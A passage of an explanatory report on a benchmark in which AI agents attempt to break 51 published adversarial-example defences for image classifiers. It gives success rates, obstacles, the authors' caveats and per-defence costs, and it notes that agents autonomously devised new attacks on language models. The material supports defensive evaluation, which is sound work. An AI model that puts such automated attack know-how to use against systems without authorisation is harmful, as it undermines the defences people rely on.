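| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

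The first version shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and then succeeded with FGSM on 13 and with PGD on 11. Old software was a major obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agents never found the right remedy. One agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that was useless for the attack. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

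Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some of the 51 defences, so a successful run does not always mean that the original defence is broken. A score of 100% may also be impossible, because some of the adversarially trained networks in the collection may keep more than half their clean accuracy under any attack.

The main change for a defender is the price of a first test. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version, so it makes sense to run an agent on a new defence before publishing or deploying it. If the agent succeeds, the defender can confirm the result with the script from step 8. A failure is only weak evidence that the defence holds, because the agent may have struggled with messy or outdated code. Such code offers little protection, since an attacker could rewrite it or use a better agent.

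The scores also come from 2025 models, so they are better treated as a minimum for what current agents can do. Agents may also not be limited to known attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help developed new attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. No comparable result has been established for image classifiers, but relying on attacks being hard to invent is increasingly risky.
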